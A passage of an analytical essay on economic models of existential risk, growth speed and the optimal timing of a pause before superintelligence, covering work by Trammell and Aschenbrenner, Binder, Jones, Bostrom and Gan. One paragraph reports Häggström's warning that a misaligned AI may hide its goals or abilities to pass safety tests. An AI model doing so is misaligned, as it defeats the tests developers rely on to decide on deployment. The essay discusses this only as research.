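Trammell and Aschenbrenner's defence is that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and the lives they could lose become more valuable to them, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it for pollution, which can worsen as a country industrialises and ease when its people become rich enough to insist on clean air.

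In the model, one planner decides for the whole world. Technology at level A allows a maximum consumption of A, and the planner lets people consume a fraction x of it, so that C = A·x. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as income that people lose because the planner bans risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

δ = k·A^α·x^β,

where k is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly danger grows with technology if nobody makes any sacrifice, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice reduces it. In the simulation α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the fraction consumed cuts it to a quarter. When technology doubles, the planner can keep consumption where it was by halving x. The hazard rate is then half what it was before. This is possible only because the model assumes that β is larger than α.

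Early on, the planner sets x = 1 and accepts each new technology despite its dangers, because people need the income. The hazard rate rises. At some level of wealth, the planner starts to make sacrifices, and from then on keeps the benefit of a little more consumption equal to the cost of the extra danger. If V is the value that the planner places on the future, this balance is

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·V.

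The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected loss. The number γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, so going from 2 to 4 units adds 0.25 and going from 4 to 8 adds 0.125. In this case, no amount of consumption can raise utility above 1.

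Whether humanity has any chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so V is also limited, while the left side of the equation shrinks toward zero as consumption grows. The planner must therefore keep cutting the hazard rate. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially and H is finite. If γ is 1, the left side stays constant while V grows in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls like 1/t. This is too slow to keep H finite, because the years from 200 to 400 add as much risk as the years from 100 to 200, and so on. If γ is below 1, the two sides can grow at the same pace, and the hazard rate settles at a positive level. A catastrophe is then certain, even though the planner is acting optimally by their own preferences.

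Macroeconomists commonly estimate that γ is between 1 and 2, which favours survival. But their evidence comes from how people work, save and invest at ordinary incomes. The survival result holds only if γ stays above 1 at incomes far higher than anyone has ever had.

Acceleration still helps by shortening the time the world spends at each level of technology, and now also by bringing forward the period in which people want strict regulation. A planner who foresees the acceleration may also tighten safety policy before anyone is richer, because a better future is more worth protecting.

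Survival still requires growth under the planner's safety policy. With the simulation's exponents, technology that grew as a power of time instead of exponentially would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time to leave any chance of permanent survival. If technology grew by a fixed amount each year, the planner would not get rich fast enough to bring the hazard rate down in time.

### What the simulation shows

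Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and γ is 1.5. They take these three values from the middle of the range used in macroeconomics. They choose the other parameters, which nobody has measured, so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and so that the curve is easy to see.

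Under these assumptions, the chance that humanity survives all future human-caused risks is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly leaped forward by ten years, the world would skip ten years that each have a hazard rate of slightly more than 0.1 percent, which would lower H by about 0.011. This would multiply the chance of survival by e^(0.011), or about 1.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points.

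In the simulation, leaping ahead by a decade of progress in every field, with no drawbacks, raises the probability of survival by less than one percentage point. The leap avoids only the risk of the years it skips, and those years aren't very dangerous. If today's hazard rate were five times higher, the leap would avoid about five times as much risk.

Greater patience would reduce risk more than better technology would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a permanent rise in the level of technology with an equally large proportional cut in the planner's discount rate. With the simulation's parameters, their formulas imply that once the planner is rich, 1 percent more technology lowers the hazard rate by about 0.2 percent, while a 1 percent cut in the discount rate lowers it by about 0.8 percent. The extra technology can lower it more than the cut does only if γ is above 2. A campaign to make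 governments care more about future generations might therefore be worth several times as much as a campaign for growth of the same proportional size, though nobody knows which would be easier to win.

### Would anyone buy the safety?

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's earlier model makes consumption the source of existential risk. The most worrying dangers seem to come from the growth of technology. A society that consumes less still knows how to make a pathogen, so its willingness to give up consumption may not reduce the risk much.

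Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model answers this criticism, and it partly does. The hazard rate now rises with technology, and the sacrifice can be disease monitoring or a ban on a risky process. But the criticism still applies to the assumption that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always offset the dangers of its latest inventions by spending its latest gains on safety. This is plausible for pandemics, where money buys sensors, masks and vaccines. It is much less obvious for an invention that has no defence at any price, such as the dominant recipes for ruin that worry Nielsen. If β were no larger than α, the planner could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

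Some evidence suggests that safety is cheap at present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) that 400 billion dollars of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the decade's existential risk from 1.85 percent to at most 1.75 percent. That spending is less than 0.07 percent of world consumption, and it would cut the risk by more than 5 percent. To match these figures, β would have to be about 87, far above the 2 used in the simulation. The baseline risk comes from Ord's guesses and could be badly wrong, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the estimate of β depends on the proportional cut in risk, not on the baseline.

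Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments spend far less on safety than even an ordinary discount rate would justify. This is a problem for the Kuznets curve, because risk falls along the curve only if societies decide to spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more hopeful, and finds that the data are consistent with models in which societies gradually put safety ahead of growth. Both could be true, since a society might be moving in the right direction but much too slowly.

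The world doesn't have a single planner, either. When Aschenbrenner posted his draft on a forum as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), one commenter, apparently Shulman, objected that competition drives risk more than the level of consumption does. The nuclear powers of the Cold War built tens of thousands of warheads because they feared each other, and getting richer helped them pay for more. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner restate the Kuznets curve and add that a lack of coordination could prevent it.

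Under the planner's equation, a government that bears the full cost of its safety measures but counts only a tenth of the world's loss from a catastrophe would act as if V were a tenth as large. At the same level of consumption, it would tolerate ten times the hazard rate. The hazard rate would still fall as the government grew richer, but from a much higher peak. This calculation covers only the neglect of other people's losses. A government that thinks it must take risks to keep up with a rival may not reduce the hazard rate at all as it gets richer.

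Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts reviewed the 2020 draft in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*. They found some common objections weak and others strong, and concluded that the paper shouldn't change readers' views much. That seems fair if the Kuznets curve is read as a forecast, but the curve is more useful as a description of what a competent world would do and what the actual world loses by falling short. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusion, and mention a case in which safety improves independently of technology and faster progress makes catastrophe certain.

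### Risk from taking new steps

The discussion so far concerns state risk. If the danger instead comes from developing new technologies, acceleration fits the same steps into fewer years, and it is no longer clear that this reduces total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner capture this by adding the speed of progress to the hazard rate:

δ = k·A^α·s^ζ·x^β.

The exponent ζ measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of progress. If policy is fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk of getting there is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

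If ζ is below 1, faster progress still lowers the total risk. With ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts it by about 29 percent. If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no difference, because each experiment carries the same risk whether people run it alone or alongside a hundred others. If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises the total risk, and with ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles it. The value of ζ could exceed 1 if the people who check experiments for danger can handle only so many at a time, or if new technologies interact in ways that nobody has had time to study.

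The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model has ζ = 1. Each proportional advance in technology is like a pull of the trigger, and total risk depends on the number of pulls, not how quickly they happen. Since a world that stops advancing is perfectly safe in this model, a planner with γ above 1 eventually chooses to stop for good. For example, let γ = 2, and let each 1 percent advance in technology carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The planner stops when consumption reaches 11 times the level at which life is barely worth living, because beyond that point the risk of further advances outweighs the benefit of higher consumption.

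Stopping is fatal if existing technology is dangerous, as the stagnation argument assumes, but it is the safest choice if only new technology is dangerous. Jones's conclusion is also sensitive to the value of ζ, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, without safety policy, permanent stagnation can be the planner's best choice only if ζ is exactly 1. If ζ is slightly above 1, very slow progress carries almost no risk per step, so the planner prefers it to stopping.

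Safety policy can restore the case for faster progress. Once the planner is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1). With the simulation's values this limit is 5, so acceleration could lower total risk even if the danger of each step rises steeply with speed. This is because faster progress makes the planner more cautious at each moment, and that caution applies to every experiment under way at the time.

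There are two reasons not to rely on this result. First, it assumes that a safety measure costs the same whether it protects against one experiment or many. Monitoring waste water for new pathogens works like this, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Second, the higher limit applies only after sacrifices have begun, which in the simulation happens about 25 years from now. Until then the limit is 1, so even in the model, faster progress today would increase transition risk if ζ is above 1.

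### The safest speed

The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. Slow progress then prolongs the danger from existing technology, and fast progress makes each new step more dangerous, so total risk may be lowest at some speed in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this idea more prominence in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They conclude in the abstract that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

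An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let g be the yearly growth rate of technology, and let the yearly hazard be 0.001 + 2.5g². The first term is state risk, and the second is transition risk that rises with the square of speed. To compare speeds fairly, we need the risk of covering the same distance, say one unit of log technology, which means multiplying technology by about 2.72. This takes 1/g years, so the cumulative risk is

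(0.001 + 2.5g²) / g = 0.001/g + 2.5g.

The first part of the risk falls as progress speeds up, and the second part rises. Total risk is lowest where the two parts are equal, at g = 0.02, or 2 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of technology | Yearly hazard | Years needed | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00106 | 200 | 0.213 |
| 1% | 0.00125 | 100 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 0.00200 | 50 | 0.100 |
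| 4% | 0.00500 | 25 | 0.125 |
| 8% | 0.01700 | 12.5 | 0.213 |

Total risk is exactly the same at twice the optimal speed as at half of it. People would notice the yearly hazard, which is lowest at the slowest speed in the table, even though that speed is one of the two with the highest total risk.

The best speed depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. If state risk were 0.003 percent a year, as in McAleese's total, the best speed would drop from 2 percent to about 0.35 percent. If new steps were four times as dangerous, it would halve to 1 percent. The best speed would be zero only if state risk were zero.

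2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the newer version, quotes that version's claim that the safest growth rate is positive as long as there is any state risk. The blog infers that slowing down usually raises the chance of disaster, and tells executives that risk must be "outrun". This doesn't follow, because the world may already be growing faster than the safest rate, in which case slowing down would reduce total risk.

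Waiting also gives people time to learn about a technology, a benefit these models mostly leave out. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. Deploying a technology more widely reveals its effects but may be irreversible. Waiting reveals some effects, such as side effects that take years to appear, but delays the benefits. In the paper's model, a company controls the technology, knows at least as much as the regulator, and gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does.

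They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A tax or a fixed ceiling gives no better guarantee. The limit works because a company that stays below it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. Their argument is stronger if time also allows people to develop safeguards. However, they study one technology by itself, so the only downside of waiting in their analysis is lost benefits, and they leave out the background risk that adds up in the meantime.

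### Centuries and decades

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, when people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the first hundred years of one graph, faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction.

The 2024 simulation has the same feature. Its cumulative risk from today onward is about 0.43. Less than a tenth of this comes in the 25 years before the peak, and at least three-fifths comes more than a century from now. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, a pace at which it takes more than 170 years to halve.

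If technology grew at 4 percent a year instead of 2, the chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve and a half years would rise from about 1.4 percent to about 1.6 percent, leaving aside any early tightening of safety policy. The benefit would come later, when risk would be past its peak under faster growth but still rising under slower growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that a catastrophe in 300 years is still a catastrophe, and that anyone who wants humanity to survive should count it. This is correct, but it requires us to trust the model for centuries. The growth rate must hold up, people must go on valuing safety in the same way, and no single event may change the path of technology. People who expect superintelligence within a few decades expect such an event. If they are right, the slow decline in risk that produces most of the benefit of growth may never happen as simulated.

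### What follows for AI alone

Some readers have taken the paper as an argument against slowing AI. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, suggests that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to danger. It ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

The ten steps illustrate state risk, which grows with the time spent at each step. If each new system instead carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe no matter when people build it, the chance over ten steps is about 9.6 percent at either speed. If researchers use the time between steps to make the next one safer, the total risk is lower on the slower schedule. Moving faster shortens the period in which the intermediate systems can do harm, but that helps only if the final system is safer than they were.

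Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves point out a more basic problem. Their result holds only for a sector-neutral acceleration, so it doesn't cover speeding up or slowing down AI alone. Speeding up AI alone brings its dangers sooner, but not the vaccines, treaties and inspection methods that might have been ready for them. Slowing AI alone may give those protections time to arrive first. In Gan's model of an AI laboratory, even the order of progress within AI isn't fixed, because the same chips can go to safety research or to making models more capable.

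An agreement to restrain AI may be more like the model's safety policy than like a slowdown. The planner's sacrifices for safety include bans on risky production methods, and growth lowers risk largely because it brings such bans sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They would support measures that are targeted enough and slow general progress little enough. An agreement limited to frontier AI is clearly targeted. It is harder to judge how much it would slow general progress, because AI might speed up research in every field.

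Suppose that building a more powerful AI would bring all other technology forward by ten years. In the simulation, this would multiply the chance of survival by 1.011, so a chance of roughly 1.1 percent that the AI itself caused an existential catastrophe would cancel the benefit. If that chance were 1 in 10, as Ord estimates, the chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to about 59 percent.

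MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a much larger acceleration, with a century of progress in less than a decade. In the simulation the hazard rate never exceeds 0.2 percent a year, so skipping a century could lower H by at most 0.2 and raise the chance of survival from 65 percent to at most 79 percent. An AI with an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would cancel even the maximum gain. If that chance were 10 percent, building the AI could still raise the chance of survival to as much as 71 percent. But this best case assumes that the world skips the century's dangers entirely, whereas people would actually face them within a few years. It also assumes that the planner adjusts safety policy at once, but governments have never had to regulate a century of inventions in a decade.

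## How long to wait when waiting has its own risks

An agreement to restrain AI could give the world some choice over when to build superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers more time to make it safe, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may happen first. In several models that compare the risk of building it too early with the risk of waiting, the best delay ranges from none to many decades, depending mostly on how fast safety research progresses and whose deaths count.

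### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder proposed the simplest of these models in 2021. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as minimalist, and his own models start from the same trade-off. Let b be the background hazard rate, and let p(T) be the probability that a superintelligence launched after T years kills everyone. If the launch succeeds, the superintelligence removes all other dangers for good. The chance that humanity comes through is then

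W(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Each extra year lowers the first factor by a proportion b and raises the second, as long as safety research is making progress. Waiting is worthwhile while the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks. Setting the derivative of W to zero gives the moment to stop:

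−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) = b.

Suppose p is 30 percent today and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, so that p(T) = 0.3e^(−0.1T). The rule simplifies to p = b/(b + 0.1). If b is 0.1 percent a year, the world should launch when p reaches about 1 percent, after about 34 years. If b is 0.5 percent a year, it should launch when p is just under 5 percent, after about 18 years. These numbers are illustrative, though a b of 0.1 percent is close to what Ord's estimates imply for all the dangers other than AI.

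| Years of waiting | Chance of a good outcome, b = 0.1% a year | Chance of a good outcome, b = 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 88% | 85% |
| 20 | 94% | 87% |
| 30 | 96% | 85% |
| 40 | 96% | 81% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% |

With the lower b, most of the improvement comes in the first 20 years, and a delay of 30 years is about as good as one of 40, so the exact date matters less than one might expect. But with the higher b, waiting a century is worse than launching today.

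Other technology changes the best delay by raising or lowering b. If better vaccines and cleaner indoor air make pandemics less dangerous, the world can wait longer for safe AI. A cheap recipe for a deadly virus would shorten the best delay. If b were only 0.003 percent a year, McAleese's total for background state risks, the best delay would be about 69 years.

Whether to keep waiting depends on the hazard rate at the time of the decision. Suppose b stays at 0.1 percent for 20 years and then jumps to 2 percent because of some new weapon. After 20 years p has fallen to about 4 percent, and another year of research would improve the odds by only about 0.4 percent. The world should therefore launch just before the jump, 14 years earlier than it otherwise would have. So someone who expects dangerous inventions soon has a reason to want a shorter pause, even if the present is fairly safe.

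A single government may also use a different value of b from the one that is right for humanity. A war could destroy the government without ending the species, so the government might act as if b were 1 percent. It would then launch at a risk of about 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to about 1 percent.

Binder's model is heavily simplified. It assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch, that every failed launch kills everyone, and that p falls simply because time passes. If b never falls toward zero, launching eventually is always optimal in the model, for the same reason that permanent stagnation is fatal when existing technology is dangerous.

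### How much risk a planner would accept

Binder counts only survival, but people might accept some risk to become richer or live longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction a planner should accept for such gains. The figures below come from the working paper, which preceded the 2024 journal version.

In Jones's first model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, though he says his risk figures are "completely made up". He values a year of an American's life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of annual consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent (a 1 percent chance of losing the equivalent of six years' consumption), so the planner chooses to use AI.

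As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. The planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, during which consumption rises by 57 percent and the chance of extinction is 4 percent. If γ is 3, the chance of extinction is 2 percent.

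If the AI has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction each year instead of 1 percent, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the gain. The planner then never uses the AI, for any of the three values of γ. When γ is 1, doubling the annual risk, which is an invented number, cuts the best period of use from 40 years to zero.

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

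| What successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. This limit doesn't apply to longer life, which adds years instead of improving each one. Medical benefits therefore justify much greater risks than economic growth does.

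Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect health. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. This second result is hard to believe, and it assumes the death rate without AI stays at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve that rate within a century, later generations would live longer without anyone taking the risk.

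Jones's planner decides whether to use AI, not when. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work can't lower the risk any further, and then apply calculations like his. We can apply his limits to the illustrative path above, where the risk starts at 30 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. A planner who accepts a risk of at most 4.9 percent would have to wait at least 18 years, and one who accepts at most 1.9 percent would have to wait at least 28. A planner with γ at 2 who expects AI to halve the death rate would have to wait only about four months. These waits give the earliest dates at which launching is better than never launching, and a later date could be better still.

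### Counting the people who die while the world waits

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and it gives no weight to people who would be born only if humanity survives. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die, and about 170,000 people die each day.

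In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. An aligned superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate, the average person would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

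The threshold depends heavily on how many years the promised medicine would add. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. Diminishing returns on extra years make less difference. Bostrom grants that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and he uses an estimate from health economics of how strong this reluctance is. On that estimate, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the threshold falls only to about 93 percent.

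The 97 percent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, so it doesn't show that people should accept a 97 percent risk. Suppose the risk is 90 percent today but halves every year. Launching now gives an expected 140 more years of life, compared with 40 from never launching. But waiting a little under five years lowers the risk to about 3 percent and gives an expected 1,206 years, so launching now would be a terrible decision even though it passes Bostrom's first test.

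He therefore goes on to ask how long to wait. Let m₀ be the death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the rate afterward, 1/1,400. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to some illustrative values.

| Fall in AI risk per year | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Best delay, initial risk 50% | Best delay, initial risk 80% |
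|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 0 | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In each column, the delay is longest when safety progress is moderately fast. Very fast research completes most of the safety work within a year or two, while very slow research adds little safety as people die waiting. Learning that safety progress is faster than expected can therefore justify either a longer or a shorter pause, depending on how fast people previously thought it was.

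Most of the refinements Bostrom tries change the best delay only moderately. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year makes distant benefits count for less, so with an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, people have a reason to launch earlier. The best date differs from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or very poor has less to lose and less time to wait than someone young and comfortable, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would probably mean launching sooner.

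Medical progress without superintelligence justifies a longer wait, because fewer people die in the meantime. If AI risk starts at 30 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 4 years. The delay would be about 10 years if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, and about 28 years if it raised it to 400. Confidence that such medicine was coming could justify a longer wait even before it arrived. In Bostrom's example, if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, we could postpone superintelligence for 50 years and face a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now.

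The effect is weaker in his more detailed models, where people discount the future and most safety gains come early. Still, progress outside frontier AI could help coordinated restraint, because a 60-year-old who expects good treatments for ageing even without frontier AI gives up much less by supporting a long pause.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry toward superintelligence, and the modest one is that it should do so if only existing people matter.

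Bostrom answered the same criticism from other readers in an online discussion. He said that the person-affecting view is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view, though he would not call it correct or endorse it all things considered. He had studied the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, in several earlier papers. He also argued that governments in practice do much more for their present citizens than for people who may live in the far future.

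That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but the choice of view still determines much of the answer. For the same illustrative path of AI risk, Binder's rule gives a delay of 34 years and Bostrom's formula gives about 4. They differ because Bostrom counts the 2.5 percent of people who die each year against waiting, whereas Binder counts only the 0.1 percent chance that humanity ends. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk.

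Häggström also thinks that Bostrom misdescribes what living people want. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. They want their children to live, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because an old person may favour delay for the sake of her grandchildren while a young person may favour speed for the sake of his parents. This argument covers relatives who are alive now, but not the wish for humanity to have a future.

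Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. A surgeon, after all, may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. Bostrom does say his analysis supports no particular policy by itself.

Some online critics pointed out that Bostrom's model has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others asked why his main calculation left out the chance of a breakthrough in longevity medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such medicine would lengthen the best delay, but noted that progress so far has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he took as a further reason to pause late rather than early.

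### Pausing late

The formula above assumes that a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom doubts this, because researchers today can't examine the systems that will eventually matter most. In a more detailed model, he separates the time before developers can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause after they can build it but before they deploy it.

He expects safety work to become much more productive at the start of that pause. Researchers could study the actual system, raise its capabilities slowly, and use it to help with their own work. The fastest gains might come within weeks or months, followed by about a year of good progress and several slower years. After that, only fundamental research would remain. With these assumed rates, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios, speeding up earlier development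 is worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner.

Researchers could also run tests during the pause. In Bostrom's model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. Its developers first treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, so their average estimate is 50 percent. If the system passes one test, the estimate falls to about 20 percent, and a second pass lowers it to about 12 percent, even before counting any improvement in the system. The best plan is then to let the test results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails.

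This relies on tests that a dangerous system can't fool, because developers learn nothing from a test that dangerous systems pass as easily as safe ones. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or abilities, and he cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that such awareness is beginning to appear.

A late pause is also hard to arrange. Bostrom prefers that a developer with a clear lead use that lead to take extra precautions, since this requires no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that current leads last only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. They would have to stop just when the technology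 was most valuable. Systems close to superintelligence might also help people make weapons or start wars, which would make waiting more dangerous.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. A national pause that exempts military work could move AI development into secret programmes run with less care. A temporary pause could also become permanent through repeated postponement. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always intends to jump in a moment. He thinks competition would usually prevent a pause from becoming permanent in this way.

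### Learning first, then catching up

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. His model follows a leading laboratory through what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard is

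λ = [h(F) + k(F) × s] × e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability and s is the speed at which it rises. The function h gives the state hazard of running a model at that level, and k gives the step hazard for each unit of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Because knowledge is a stock, what researchers learn from an early model also protects people from every later one.

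The numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not data. In the group's worked example, takeoff lasts 18 months if nobody slows down, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The group supposes that a system of outside risk assessors would cut this chance to 40 percent. Gan adds his own assumption that the system amounts to a 12-month pause at the start. He calculates that for the pause to cut the risk this much, each month of safety research at the laboratory's usual effort must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

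He then studies a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance its models. In the scenario its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then repeat its original development path, exactly one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and give the rest to safety.

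Under this policy the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent is based on safety research being only 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At the fitted value, the chance would be 2 percent. However, customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If regulators could be sure that research was at least as productive as the fitted value, the laboratory could learn for only seven and a half months, which would reduce the loss to 4 percent and keep the risk at 8 percent.

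Gan designed the policy to limit the combined hazard from three companies to about 0.05 a month and the delay to a year, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of running the final model would be 57 times the hazard limit, so research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity if all compute goes to safety, so the research would take 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

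A laboratory whose hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance under learn-then-replay is 8 percent because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

In this scenario, an early pause reduces risk because the first model is not very dangerous and nearly all the risk is still to come. Pausing for a month at the start, with the usual safety effort, lowers cumulative risk by 0.117. After about 16 months, a pause raises the risk, because the current model is then dangerous to keep running and there is little later development left to make safer.

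Gan's result moves closer to Bostrom's if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works on the final models. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the first month to the ninth. A pause starting in the ninth month lowers the risk of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. Neither change has much effect alone. So the disagreement about timing is largely about whether methods developed on weaker models will still work on stronger ones, and in this scenario being wrong about this raises the risk by only a few points. Bostrom's late pause comes after developers have built the dangerous system, a stage that Gan's model doesn't cover.

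If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds state risk. In Gan's scenario, restricting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then stretch the takeoff period to 30 months and raise the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A complete pause at the start, however, would lower the chance by about 5 points even without any safety progress, because compute would accumulate during the pause and the laboratory would then move quickly through the most dangerous levels. This holds only if faster progress doesn't make each step riskier. If it does, the accumulated compute could make the world less safe.

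Gan leaves out background risk, and the danger in his model ends when the takeoff period does. He also assumes the laboratory obeys the rules, though a companion paper studies agreements between countries. The policy is therefore better understood as a demonstration of what a year could achieve under favourable conditions than as a forecast.

### How much safety a pause buys

All these results depend on how quickly the risk from AI falls during a pause, and each model handles this differently.

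| Model | What happens to AI risk during the wait | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | It falls by a fixed proportion each year | Background catastrophes |
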